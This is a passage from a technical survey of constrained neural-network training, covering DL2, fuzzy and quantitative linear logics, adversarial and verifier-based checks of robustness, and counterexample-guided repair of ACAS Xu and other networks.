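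As the theory predicts, HumanEval samples received larger multipliers. Under the unclipped constraint, nearly all test samples had a loss below 1.5, while ordinary training left a longer tail of large losses. (A loss of 1.5 means that the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of 22%, so a sample below that level can still be misclassified.) The clipped version, with $\gamma=1$, lowered the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and improved accuracy there by 10.0%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7% because most of the increase was on samples that the classifier still got right, which makes this a good trade for this task. However, these results cover only test samples from the same two collections, and a bound that holds for nearly all samples does not meet the problem's definition, which requires a probability of one.

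The companion paper *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the idea to small language models, fine-tuning them on three tasks with a separate constraint for each sample. In the safety task, the model stays as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe reference model, while its probability of refusing must be above one threshold for every harmful prompt and below another for every harmless one. In the second task, the model must choose between answering directly, asking a follow-up question, reporting that a tool is missing and calling a tool. The constraints set a minimum probability for the right choice and a maximum for each wrong one. In the third task, the model ranks text passages and favours short ones, provided each relevant passage outscores the irrelevant ones by a margin.

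Their algorithm uses a squared penalty alongside the multipliers, which handles non-convex problems better. It also allows violations but penalizes them in proportion to the square of their size. Hounie and colleagues prefer this to tolerating a small fraction of violations, because those could be arbitrarily large. Across the three tasks, the method reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. Training still applies the constraints to sampled prompts, so the safety task constrains refusals over a distribution of harmful prompts, and the effect on prompts outside that distribution remains unknown.

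### Rare, shifted and adversarial inputs

All the probabilistic results above allow violations on a set of inputs that has small probability, and none of them identifies that set. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this about their scenario theorem. Whether it matters depends on how the system is used. A system that handles a million inputs a day with a violation rate of 0.0001 produces about 100 violations a day. If all the violations occur on one rare kind of input, the violation rate for that kind may be 100%.

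The guarantees also hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. If conditions change so that no set of inputs becomes more than $r$ times as likely as before, the violation rate is at most $r\varepsilon$. For $r = 10$, a bound of 0.0001 becomes 0.001. If the new conditions produce inputs that previously had probability zero, the guarantees don't limit how often those inputs violate the constraint. For instance, a test on simulated encounters covers real ones only to the extent that the simulator generates them about as often as they occur.

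Berner and colleagues give face recognition for identity checks as an example of a task that needs accuracy at every input. Someone who wants to pass as another person searches for an input that the network gets wrong, rather than drawing a face at random. Once the search succeeds, the attacker can use that input every time. The violation rate on the attacker's inputs is then 100%, even if it is one in a billion on everyone else's.

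## Training experiments: constraints on samples against constraints on neighbourhoods

Before each weight update, a training algorithm can search near every training sample for an input that breaks the constraint, as an attacker would, and then change the weights to reduce the violation there. Fischer and colleagues built this method into DL2, a differentiable logic, which is a set of rules that turns a logical formula into a loss that gradient descent can reduce. They compared it with training that applies constraints to the samples alone.

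### From a formula to a loss

The simplest DL2 formulas compare two numbers. The loss of "$a$ is at most $b$" is the amount by which $a$ exceeds $b$. "And" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them:

$$L(a\le b)=\max(a-b,0),\qquad L(\varphi\wedge\psi)=L(\varphi)+L(\psi),\qquad L(\varphi\vee\psi)=L(\varphi)\cdot L(\psi).$$

The loss for the constraint $a\ne b$ is a positive constant if the two numbers are equal and zero otherwise, and $a<b$ means "$a\le b$ and $a\ne b$". DL2 has no rule for negation, so it rewrites the formula until no negation is left. For example, "not $a\le b$" becomes $b<a$, and "not ($\varphi$ and $\psi$)" becomes "(not $\varphi$) or (not $\psi$)".

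One of the constraints in the paper asks a classifier of small photographs to be decisive about groups of similar classes. The probability of "people", which adds up the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman, must be either very low or very high, and the same goes for trees and 18 other groups. Take 0.05 and 0.95 as the limits, and suppose the network gives 0.3 to people and 0.6 to trees. Then

$$L_{\text{people}}=(0.3-0.05)(0.95-0.3)=0.1625,\qquad L_{\text{trees}}=(0.6-0.05)(0.95-0.6)=0.1925,$$

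and the two groups together have a loss of 0.355. The slope of the first term is 0.4 and that of the second is −0.2, so gradient descent lowers the probability of people and raises that of trees. Once the probability of people reaches 0.05, the first factor is zero and the second no longer matters. (At exactly 0.5 the slope is zero too, so this term gives no push in either direction even though the constraint fails.)

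Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is zero if and only if the formula holds. This follows because losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only when every term is, and a product is zero when at least one factor is. The theorem applies to a single formula with particular inputs and weights filled in, so it doesn't cover "for every $z$", which DL2 handles separately.

The size of a non-zero loss depends on the units used. In their 2023 comparison of differentiable logics, Flinkow and colleagues point out that DL2 gives $21000\le20000$ a much larger loss than $21\le20$, although both exceed the limit by 5%. When "and" joins conditions on different scales, the one with larger numbers can dominate training.

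### The search and the weight update

For a constraint on neighbourhoods, DL2 sets up two opposed optimisations. One looks for a counterexample $z$ near the sample $x$, and the other looks for weights that satisfy the constraint at that $z$. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of samples.
2. For each sample $x$, search its neighbourhood $B$ for a point $z^*$ that makes $L(\neg\varphi)$, the loss of the negated constraint, as small as possible.
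3. Compute $L(\varphi)$ at $z^*$, multiply it by a chosen weight, and add the ordinary classification loss.
4. Hold $z^*$ fixed and change the network's weights to reduce the total.

The search in step 2 is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves $z$ a short way down the slope of $L(\neg\varphi)$ and projects it back into $B$ if it has left. For a box, projection means clipping each coordinate to its limits. The distance limit could instead be another term in the loss, but Fischer and colleagues found that hard to optimise, because the distance and the network's scores have different magnitudes and the search ends up optimising only one of them. DL2 therefore takes such limits out of the formula whenever they describe a convex set with a fast projection.

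The search for violations minimises the loss of the negated constraint because the loss of the constraint itself is flat where the constraint holds. Take $f(z)\le1$ at a point where $f(z)=0.8$. The constraint's loss and its gradient are both zero there, so maximising this loss gives the search no direction. The negation's loss is $1-0.8=0.2$, and reducing it increases $f$. However, this loss reaches zero as soon as $f$ passes 1, so the search stops at the first violation it finds, which may be a mild one.

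If the search always found the point in $B$ with the highest loss, zero loss at $z^*$ would prove that the constraint holds on all of $B$, because any counterexample would have a higher loss. But PGD can get stuck at another point, and then zero loss proves only that the constraint holds at that point.

### The paired experiments of 2019

Constraints on samples can be useful without search, because many of them need no labels. Fischer and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, with labels for only a fifth of the training images. Applying the group constraint to another three fifths, without labels, raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%. They also trained a network to compute shortest distances in small graphs from rules alone, such as "neighbouring nodes differ by at most one". Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained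 on the correct distances.

The supervised experiments with DL2 pair constraints on training samples with constraints on neighbourhoods. They use MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). Every neighbourhood constraint in the table allows each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Constraint accuracy is the percentage of cases that pass, and a neighbourhood case passes if the constraint holds at the point that PGD found. The arrows go from the results of ordinary training to the results of training with DL2, and the last column compares their times per epoch (one pass through the training data).

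| Constraint | Data | Constraint accuracy (%) | Prediction accuracy (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, samples | MNIST | 97.90 → 99.41 | 99.57 → 98.26 | 1.8× |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 94.50 → 98.36 | 92.33 → 88.13 | 1.7× |
| | CIFAR-10 | 91.39 → 95.46 | 92.11 → 89.46 | 2.5× |
| Robustness, neighbourhoods | MNIST | 0 → 99.96 | 99.56 → 99.60 | 61× |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0 → 99.91 | 92.56 → 92.93 | 38× |
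| | CIFAR-10 | 0 → 99.95 | 92.18 → 92.18 | 10× |
| Lipschitz, samples | MNIST | 9.65 → 99.90 | 99.54 → 97.90 | 1.7× |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 5.62 → 99.78 | 92.66 → 89.08 | 1.6× |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5.00 → 99.41 | 91.39 → 90.57 | 1.9× |
| Lipschitz, neighbourhoods | MNIST | 0 → 100 | 99.62 → 99.56 | 5.6× |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0 → 98.64 | 92.79 → 81.10 | 53× |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0 → 99.55 | 92.11 → 92.05 | 7.2× |

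The most striking contrast is in the robustness rows for MNIST, where the network met the sample version 97.90% of the time after ordinary training but never met the neighbourhood version. The two robustness formulas impose different conditions (see the first section), so we can infer little from this gap about the effect of the range of inputs covered. Pairs of samples that lie far apart also pass the sample version automatically, so a high score may partly reflect how few pairs are close.

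The threshold in the neighbourhood version is also unclear. The paper requires the logarithm of the correct class's probability to exceed 0.52, but the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no network could satisfy this. Reading 0.52 as a plain probability doesn't work either. Any image that met the constraint would then be classified correctly, so the constraint accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed the prediction accuracy of 92.18% on the same images, but the table lists 99.95%. The experiment probably tested a weaker condition than correct classification throughout the neighbourhood.

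The Lipschitz formulas match better, but the slope limit was the same for samples and neighbourhoods only on CIFAR-10, where it was 1.0. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was 1.0 for samples and 0.1 or 0.3 for neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training satisfied the sample version 5% of the time and the neighbourhood version 0%, and DL2 raised both above 99%. This is the most direct comparison in the paper, and the gap between the two versions is much smaller than in the robustness rows.

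The constraint about cars, trucks and dogs also has the same form in both versions, but the required margin between the scores was 0.01 for samples and 1.0 for neighbourhoods. After ordinary training, constraint accuracy was 93.67% for samples and 50.47% for neighbourhoods. The full constraint has rules for only five of the ten classes, so if the test counted all images equally, half of them passed automatically. In that case, 87% of the images with a rule passed the sample version, and only about 1% passed the neighbourhood version. DL2 raised constraint accuracy to 99.68% for samples and 99.42% for neighbourhoods. Prediction accuracy rose slightly with the sample version, from 91.69% to 91.91%, and fell from 91.89% to 88.99% with the neighbourhood version.

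Two results were bad. The neighbourhood version of the Lipschitz condition lowered prediction accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by nearly 12 points, which is more than the paper's summary that accuracy "slightly decreases" suggests. DL2 also did poorly on the segment constraint, which requires the outputs along the line between two samples to change gradually from one sample's output to the other's. It raised constraint accuracy only from 17.58% to 42.19% on MNIST and from 21.24% to 53.16% on Fashion-MNIST. Even these gains required compressing each image to 40 numbers, because a pixel-by-pixel blend of two images makes little sense.

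Fischer and colleagues report that an epoch took roughly twice as long as the baseline with sample constraints and ten times as long with neighbourhood constraints. Their detailed timings for neighbourhood constraints, including the segment constraint, range from 2.3 to 61 times the baseline. The number of search steps explains some of this range, since they used up to 50 steps on the smaller images and 5 to 10 on CIFAR-10. It doesn't explain why the Lipschitz constraint took 5.6 times as long as the baseline on MNIST but 53 times as long on Fashion-MNIST, with the same architecture, image size and number of steps.

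Each figure in the table comes from whichever of the last 25 epochs had the highest product of the two accuracies, so the results look somewhat better than those of a typical epoch. The paper also omits the most direct test of the difference between the ranges, which would be to train on the sample version of a constraint and measure the neighbourhood version.

### What "for all" means in a loss

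Differentiable logics translate "for all" into arithmetic in several ways so that it can be used in a loss. Suppose the constraint is $f(x)\le1$ and we check it at four inputs. Network A exceeds the limit by 1 at one input and satisfies it at the other three. Network B exceeds it by 0.3 at all four.

| Meaning of "for all" | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" over all inputs, as DL2's sum | 1.0 | 1.2 | A |
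| mean | 0.25 | 0.3 | A |
| worst input | 1.0 | 0.3 | B |

Under the sum and the mean, a smaller total violation is better, even if all of it falls on one input. The two differ only in scale, so for DL2 a larger minibatch has the same effect as a larger weight on the constraint. Under the worst-input rule, only the largest violation counts, no matter how many other inputs come close to it. Network A is better if most inputs must be safe, and network B is better if large violations are dangerous.

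Finite conjunction behaves differently in the fuzzy logics, which give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Gödel logic takes the minimum for "and", which is the worst-input rule again, so only the worst input affects the gradient. Product logic multiplies the degrees of truth. For a minibatch of 256 inputs, each 0.9 true, the product is about $2\times10^{-12}$, and its slope is tiny as well. Łukasiewicz logic adds up each statement's shortfall from 1 and gives a truth of 0 once the total is 1 or more. Ten inputs that are each 0.9 true reach that total, and beyond it the slope is zero.

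All of these can be applied to the samples in a minibatch, where they express sample constraints. Flinkow and colleagues did this in their 2023 comparison, which did not include neighbourhoods. With the rule about similar classes on CIFAR-10, DL2 raised constraint accuracy only from 48.65% to 52.21%, while the best fuzzy version reached 90.74%. Prediction accuracy fell by less than a percentage point in both cases. But the ranking depends on the weight given to the constraint. They tried 15 weights with every logic and found that a poor choice could put a logic that ought to do badly ahead of one that ought to do well.

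A finite "and" cannot cover every point in a ball of real-valued inputs, so the remaining option is to train on the worst case that a search can find. DL2 searches near each training sample and averages the losses at the points it finds. Training therefore reduces typical worst cases, but one very bad neighbourhood among 60,000 barely changes the average.

Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, object that DL2 leaves "for all" outside its formal language, which makes its meaning depend on the search procedure. They propose a language with quantifiers in it, where "for all $x$" takes the value of the statement at its worst point under a given distribution. (Their printed definition integrates over a ball that shrinks to that point and omits to divide by the ball's probability, so for an ordinary density it gives zero. The division is easy to add.)

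Putting the quantifier into the language creates another difficulty. In ordinary logic, "for all $z$, $A$ and $B$" means the same as "for all $z$, $A$, and for all $z$, $B$". Suppose $A$ fails by 1 at one point, $B$ fails by 1 at another, and neither fails anywhere else. With DL2's sum, the first formula has a worst-case loss of 1, because no single point violates both conditions. The second has a loss of $1+1=2$, because it adds the worst cases of $A$ and $B$. Ślusarz and colleagues show that the two forms are guaranteed to agree only in Gödel logic, where "and" is itself a minimum. In the other logics, replacing a formula with a logically equivalent one can change the training.

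### From balls to boxes

A ball around a photograph makes sense because all pixels have the same scale. For a controller whose inputs include speeds, angles and positions, one radius for all of them does not. The 2025 framework of Flinkow and colleagues therefore accepts constraints of the form

$$\forall x:\ P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $P$ sets a lower and an upper limit for each input and $Q$ is any formula about the outputs. The framework turns $P$ into a box for the search and $Q$ into a loss by the rules of a chosen differentiable logic. The box can surround a sample, with a different width in each direction, or have fixed limits like the regions in ACAS Xu. With fixed limits, the same training method applies to a whole-domain constraint over a stated region.

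DL2 already allowed general boxes, but its experiments didn't use them. The 2025 experiments do, though they still place each box relative to an individual input. One experiment uses MNIST, with the usual cubes around images. The other uses a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network receives six quantities, including velocity, pitch angle and position, and shifts the drone's centre of mass so that it follows a straight descending line. One property requires the output to make the drone pitch down when it is far above the line. Another limits how fast the output may change near the line.

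Flinkow and colleagues measured constraint accuracy at random points in each box and at points found by PGD. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first property was 96.88% at random points and 34.38% at PGD points. DL2 raised the accuracy at PGD points to 98.44%. For the limit on the rate of change, ordinary training gave 57.81% at random points and 0% at PGD points, while DL2 reached 71.88% at PGD points and fuzzy logic 93.75%. All the percentages for the drone are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 test inputs, so a difference of a few percentage points may come from only two or three inputs.

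The constraints reduced control quality. The network's output ranges only from 0.181 to 0.193, and its typical error rose from 0.00036 after ordinary training (about 3% of that range) to 0.0022 (18%) with the fuzzy-logic version of the rate limit. On MNIST, DL2 raised constraint accuracy under attack from 0.49% to 92.38% but lowered prediction accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. Fuzzy logic reached almost the same constraint accuracy, but prediction accuracy fell to 86.27%.

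A box with constant bounds can't express "above the line", because that property relates the drone's height to its horizontal position. Flinkow and colleagues therefore had to approximate the original properties, and they note that more exact shapes would require more computation.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Ordinary logic counts a violation of 0.01 and a violation of 10 both as "false". Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) criticise DL2's theorem on these grounds in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. They argue that the theorem gives a meaning only to a loss of exactly zero, which never occurs in practice, and doesn't explain why reducing a loss from 0.5 to 0.1 should bring the network closer to satisfying the constraint.

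The first complaint needs some qualification. DL2's loss on a single input is often exactly zero, because an "at most" constraint adds no loss once the inequality holds. A constraint accuracy of 99.9% means that the loss was zero in 99.9% of the cases tested. But training reduces the average loss over a training set, which rarely reaches zero.

Their alternative, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), uses the whole number line. A negative value means that a statement holds with room to spare, and a positive value means that it fails. For two statements with values $a$ and $b$, "and" and "or" are

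$$\frac1p\log\left(e^{pa}+e^{pb}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac1p\log\left(e^{-pa}+e^{-pb}\right).$$

The number $p$ sets the hardness of the operators, so as it grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values and "or" approaches the smaller. With $a=0.3$, $b=0.1$ and $p=5$, "and" gives 0.363, a little above the larger value. The worse violation receives 73% of the gradient and the other receives 27%. Gödel logic would send all of the gradient to the worse violation, and DL2 would split it equally.

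Both statements keep some influence however far apart their values are, a property called shadow-lifting. Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no "and" with this property can both be associative and leave "$A$ and $A$" equal to $A$. QLL's "and" is associative, but joining a statement to itself changes its value by $(\log 2)/p$.

This softness can produce false passes. If two statements both fail by 0.1, then at $p=5$ the soft "or" has a value of −0.039, which counts as a pass although neither statement holds. The soft "and" can only err in the other direction, by failing when both statements hold, because its value is never below the larger of the two statements' values. A value of at most zero corresponds exactly to a true formula only in the limit of infinite $p$.

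Capucci and colleagues give every value of the loss a meaning. They define the degree of satisfaction as $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so a loss of 0.5 corresponds to 0.61 and a loss of −0.5 to 1.65. They prove that this number equals the strength of the best proof of the formula in a system where proofs have numerical strengths, so lowering the loss raises satisfaction in a precise sense. However, the theorem concerns one network at one input. As in DL2, "for all" remains outside the logic, and a PGD search stands in for it. The loss at the point found therefore doesn't show how well the formula is satisfied at points that the search missed.

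The companion paper *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* tests the logic in training. The networks are very small, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, so that the verifier Marabou can check them. For every constraint, the paper reports the percentage of test images for which a PGD attack finds no violation and, for a random subset, the percentage for which Marabou proves the constraint on the whole neighbourhood. The table gives averages over five training runs on MNIST, where the correct class must keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. STL is a loss that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for signal temporal logic, a language for properties of signals over time.

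| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Survives attack with its own loss (%) | Survives attack with QLL's loss (%) | Proved (%) | Undecided after 30 s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

When each network was attacked using the loss from its own training, Gödel logic clearly performed best and QLL worst, but the verifier reversed this order. For the networks trained with Gödel logic, the verifier found counterexamples near 99.6% of the images it checked, while the attack using Gödel's own loss had succeeded on only 5.3%. Training had produced networks on which that particular attack usually failed, but which had almost no robustness.

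A flat loss is a likely cause. The experiments search by maximising the loss of the constraint. In the fuzzy logics and DL2, this loss has no slope wherever the constraint holds, so a search that starts from a correctly classified image has no slope to follow. QLL and STL still have a slope there because their values keep falling below zero. The comparison isn't quite fair to the original DL2 system, though, which minimises the loss of the negated constraint and so has a slope at such points.

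QLL also did well on a Fashion-MNIST constraint that forbids confusing clothing with footwear. Marabou proved the constraint for 97.4% of the images after training with QLL at $p=1$, compared with 31.0% after training with DL2. However, prediction accuracy with QLL was 84.4%, compared with 87.4% after ordinary training.

The paper's results don't support its claim that QLL has substantially higher proof rates than every competing logic on every constraint. When the only requirement is a minimum score for the correct class, the formula contains no "and" or "or", and QLL and STL have identical results, with 93.4% proved on MNIST. On photographs of dice, with the rule that two opposite faces must not both be visible, STL is ahead at a hardness of 5, with 73.5% against 69.7%, and at their best settings the two logics are less than a point apart. Results also vary a lot between runs, and the 46.0%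 in the table has a standard deviation of 23.2 points. The paper calls the experiments purely demonstrative and gives no bound connecting the loss after training to the proportion of inputs that satisfy the constraint.

### Constraint accuracy under attack

An attack can miss violations, so constraint accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true value. A verifier gives a lower limit. For QLL on MNIST, the proportion of images with a fully safe neighbourhood lies between 46% and about 68%, subject to sampling error, because Marabou checked only a subset of the images.

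The spike network from the first section shows how a search can miss a violation. If the neighbourhood of the sample 0.5 has a radius of 0.3, it runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and includes the peak at 0.25, where the output is 2 and the limit is 1. The output and slope are both 0 at the sample, so a search that starts there doesn't move and finds no violation. A search from a random point succeeds only if it starts to the left of 0.375, which happens 29% of the time. Ten random starts raise the chance of success to 97%. But this network has only one input variable, while an image has hundreds or thousands of directions in which a narrow spike could lie.

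Constraint accuracies from different attacks are therefore not comparable. The figures near 100% in the DL2 experiments come from searches of at most 50 steps (at most 10 on CIFAR-10) that used the same loss as the training. The 2026 experiments used a stronger version of PGD, but attacks with DL2's loss still overstated robustness by a wide margin. Attacking every network with several losses, including some not used to train it, gives a tighter upper limit on its true constraint accuracy. The gap between the Gödel figures of 94.7% and 0.3% would have revealed the problem even without a verifier.

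The radius matters as much as the attack. With QLL, Marabou proved the MNIST constraint for 88.2% of images at half the training radius and 46.0% at the full radius. All these percentages count only neighbourhoods of test samples, so violations outside those neighbourhoods do not affect them, however strong the attack or verifier.

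## Searching a whole region for violations and training on them

The searches described so far mostly stay close to training samples. If an engineer can describe the region where a constraint must hold, such as the box of distances, angles and speeds in an ACAS Xu property, a program can look for violations anywhere in that region and train the network on them.

### Finitely many weights, infinitely many constraints

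Training under a constraint on a whole region $R$ is a semi-infinite program. It has finitely many unknowns, the weights, but one constraint for each of the infinitely many inputs in $R$:

$$\min_\theta\ J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(\theta,z)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } z\in R.$$

As before, $g$ is negative wherever the network violates the constraint. $J$ is the quantity to keep small, such as the training loss or the distance from the weights of an existing network.

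No trainer can impose infinitely many constraints one at a time. The counterexample loop imposes a few and adds more as it needs them:

1. Find weights that minimise $J$ and satisfy the constraint at every point on a finite list, which starts empty.
2. Search all of $R$ for the point where $g$ is smallest.
3. If $g$ is negative there, add the point to the list and go back to step 1. Otherwise stop.

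If the search in step 2 is exhaustive and the loop stops, the weights satisfy the constraint everywhere in $R$. Boetius and colleagues prove that these weights are also optimal. Step 1 minimizes $J$ under only some of the constraints, so no weights that satisfy all of them can have a lower $J$. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the result is a local minimum too.) The loop keeps every point it finds, whereas DL2 searches afresh at each training step without keeping earlier points.

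### Two rounds on the spike

The spike network from the first section peaks at 2 when the input is 0.25, but its output is supposed to stay at or below 1. The network is linear between its kinks, so its largest value on $[0,1]$ must be at a kink or an endpoint. Evaluating it at these five points is enough to find the maximum over the whole interval. The maximum is at 0.25, so the loop adds the constraint $f(0.25)\le1$.

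Suppose that training can change only the three output weights:

$$f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.125)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.375).$$

The targets of 0 at the samples 0.5 and 1 force $b=-2a$ and $c=a$, which leaves a spike of height $a/8$. The new constraint requires $a\le8$. The smallest change that satisfies it reduces $a$ from 16 to 8, which lowers the peak to 1. The second search finds no violation, so adding one point was enough to satisfy the constraint across the whole domain.

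If the kinks can also move, training can instead remove the violation at 0.25 by sliding the whole spike 0.0625 to the right. Then $f(0.25)=1$ and the network still outputs 0 at all three samples, but the peak of 2 is now at 0.3125. The second search finds it there, and training may slide the spike again.

### When the loop ends

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for linear models. If $g$ is linear in the input and $R$ is a box or another bounded region with flat sides, the worst violation is at a corner. A corner on the list cannot become a violation again, and the region has finitely many corners. The same argument covers a single ReLU or sigmoid unit on a box.

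This also makes the loop unnecessary for linear regression, because an engineer can impose the constraint at every corner from the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for small models that predict where a key lies in a sorted database. With the stricter of two error limits, their method produced valid models in 72% of cases, compared with 58% and 30% for two existing methods that use the loop. The method is exact, so in the other 28% no model could meet the constraints with the small safety margin they included.

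In a network with hidden layers, the worst violation can lie anywhere in $R$ and can move when the weights change, as the sliding spike did. Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends for such networks on a bounded region, which is the usual case. On an unbounded region it may not. Their example has one weight $\theta$, the objective $\mathrm{ReLU}(-\theta)$ and the constraint

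$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-\theta)\ge1\quad\text{for every real } x.$$

The solution is $\theta=-1$. A loop that starts at $\theta=0$ can find the counterexample $x=0$ and move to $\theta=1$, then find $x=1$ and move to $\theta=2$, and so on, moving further from the solution each time.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the engineer tolerates violations up to some size $\tau$. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, for all weights that training can reach. The current weights satisfy the constraint at every listed point, so a new violation larger than $\tau$ must be more than $\tau/L$ away from all of them. The loop can therefore add only finitely many such points in a bounded region. With $L=16$ and $\tau=0.1$, the limit is 160 points for the interval $[0,1]$. In five dimensions, the same argument gives a limit of about 100 billion, which is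 little help in predicting how long the loop will take in practice.

The proofs for linear models also need the search to return the worst violation. Many verifiers stop at the first one they find, and Boetius and colleagues show that the loop may then fail even on a simple problem, finding the smallest $|\theta|$ for which $f(x)=\theta-x$ satisfies $f(x)\ge0$ on $[0,1]$. The worst violation is at $x=1$, and training on it gives the right answer, $\theta=1$, in one round. A verifier that stops early might return the points 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each round then sets $\theta$ to the latest point, so $\theta$ stays below 1/2 and the constraint at $x=1$ is always violated by more than 1/2.

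### Thirty-four repairs of ACAS Xu networks

Boetius and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. One ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" not be the least recommended advisory when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. They repaired 34 networks that violate this property, with a limit of three hours each. The last column of the table gives the median share of inputs on a large grid for which the repaired network still gave the original advice.

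| Source of counterexamples | Networks repaired | Same advice as before |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that finds the worst violation | 28 of 34 | 99.6% |
| Verifier that stops at the first violation | 34 of 34 | 99.5% |
| SpecAttack (a search program), then the early-stopping verifier | 34 of 34 | 99.6% |

The method that is safer in theory did worst. It usually needed fewer rounds, but each round took so long that six repairs ran out of time. None of the failed repairs in the study showed the endless rounds that are possible in theory.

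The fourth method, PGD, generally found no counterexamples on these networks, although all 34 violated the property. A loop that stopped whenever PGD found nothing would have accepted most of them unchanged. The loop can guarantee the property only if it ends with a verifier's proof.

PGD is still useful for the early rounds. Boetius and colleagues ran 50 repairs on a digit classifier, each of which had to make the network robust around 25 images. Using PGD until it found no more violations and then switching to the verifier was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs. The verifier often found more violations after the switch, and the loop then needed several more rounds before the verifier could prove that none remained.

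### Sampling perturbations instead of finding the worst one

Robustness around training samples is a semi-infinite program too. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, give every sample a ceiling $t(x,y)$, require the loss to stay below it under every allowed perturbation $\delta$, and minimise the average ceiling:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}[t(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every } \delta.$$

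Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier. Because the ceiling enters the problem linearly, the multipliers for one sample add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over perturbations. The trainer can then draw perturbations from this distribution and average their losses, instead of looking for the single worst perturbation. Robey and colleagues derive the density

$$\lambda(\delta)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\mu}{\gamma}\Big).$$

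Perturbations with a loss below the threshold $\mu$ have probability zero. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the threshold rises and the distribution concentrates on the perturbation with the highest loss. With $\mu=0$, the probability is proportional to the loss.

For the spike, suppose the loss is the amount by which $f$ exceeds 1, and perturbations can reach all of $[0,1]$. Uniform sampling gives an average loss of 0.0625. Sampling in proportion to the loss draws only inputs where $f$ exceeds 1, and the average rises to 0.67. The worst loss is 1 and occurs at a single point. In such cases, an average over a density can approach the worst loss but never reach it, so the equivalence with worst-case training holds only in the limit.

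Their algorithm, DALE, uses the version with $\mu=0$ and approximates the sampling by adding random noise to each PGD step. It also keeps the average loss on unperturbed images below a set level. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, DALE reached 85.0% accuracy on clean images and 50.1% under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary PGD training reached 83.8% and 48.1%. This was a strong result in 2021, but the robustness figures were all measured with attacks, so they are only upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

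### A solver inside training

Training can also keep the constraint satisfied from the start, so that there are no counterexamples to remove. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) does this by relying on the network's last layer being linear. If the earlier layers are fixed, the trainer can compute a range for each value that reaches the last layer, and these ranges hold for every input in the domain. Choosing last-layer weights that satisfy the constraint for all values in those ranges is then a small enough problem for a logic solver. Some constraints apply only to certain inputs, such as "if the salary is below $5,000 and there is no credit history, refuse the loan". For these, extra connections copy the relevant inputs straight to the last layer.

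At each training step, DeepSaDe computes the ranges and tries several ordinary gradient steps on the last layer, from longest to shortest, keeping the first that satisfies the constraint. If none does, the solver searches a small box in the direction of gradient descent for weights that satisfy the constraint and fit as many training examples as it can manage. If the box contains no solution, DeepSaDe flips the signs of the gradient at random and tries again. Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which can break the guarantee, so DeepSaDe saves the network as it was before that update.

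Goyal and colleagues also ran a comparison that the DL2 paper lacks. They trained other networks with a penalty for violations at the samples, then used the verifier Marabou to look for counterexamples within 0.1 of each data point, with all features scaled to $[0,1]$. In one task, the network assigns songs to genres and must label every Beatles song as rock or pop. Two penalty methods satisfied this constraint for 99.97% of the songs, but Marabou found counterexamples near 42% of the data points for one method and 29% for the other. In another task, the network predicts household expenses, whose sum must stay below income. The penalty method satisfied the constraints for 93.5% of households, but Marabou found counterexamples near 97% of them. DeepSaDe had no counterexamples in either task.

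Training with DeepSaDe on household expenses took 28 hours instead of four minutes, and the squared error was 38.4 instead of 30.5. In another task, the network reads four handwritten digits whose sum must exceed 10. DeepSaDe got all four right in 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.9% for an unconstrained network. The lower accuracy is probably due in part to the ranges, which include combinations of values that no real input produces. The solver must satisfy the constraint for those too. On a sushi-ranking task, DeepSaDe did better than a network trained with a heavy penalty, getting 11.1% of rankings fully correct against 4.1%, when both satisfied the constraint on all test cases.

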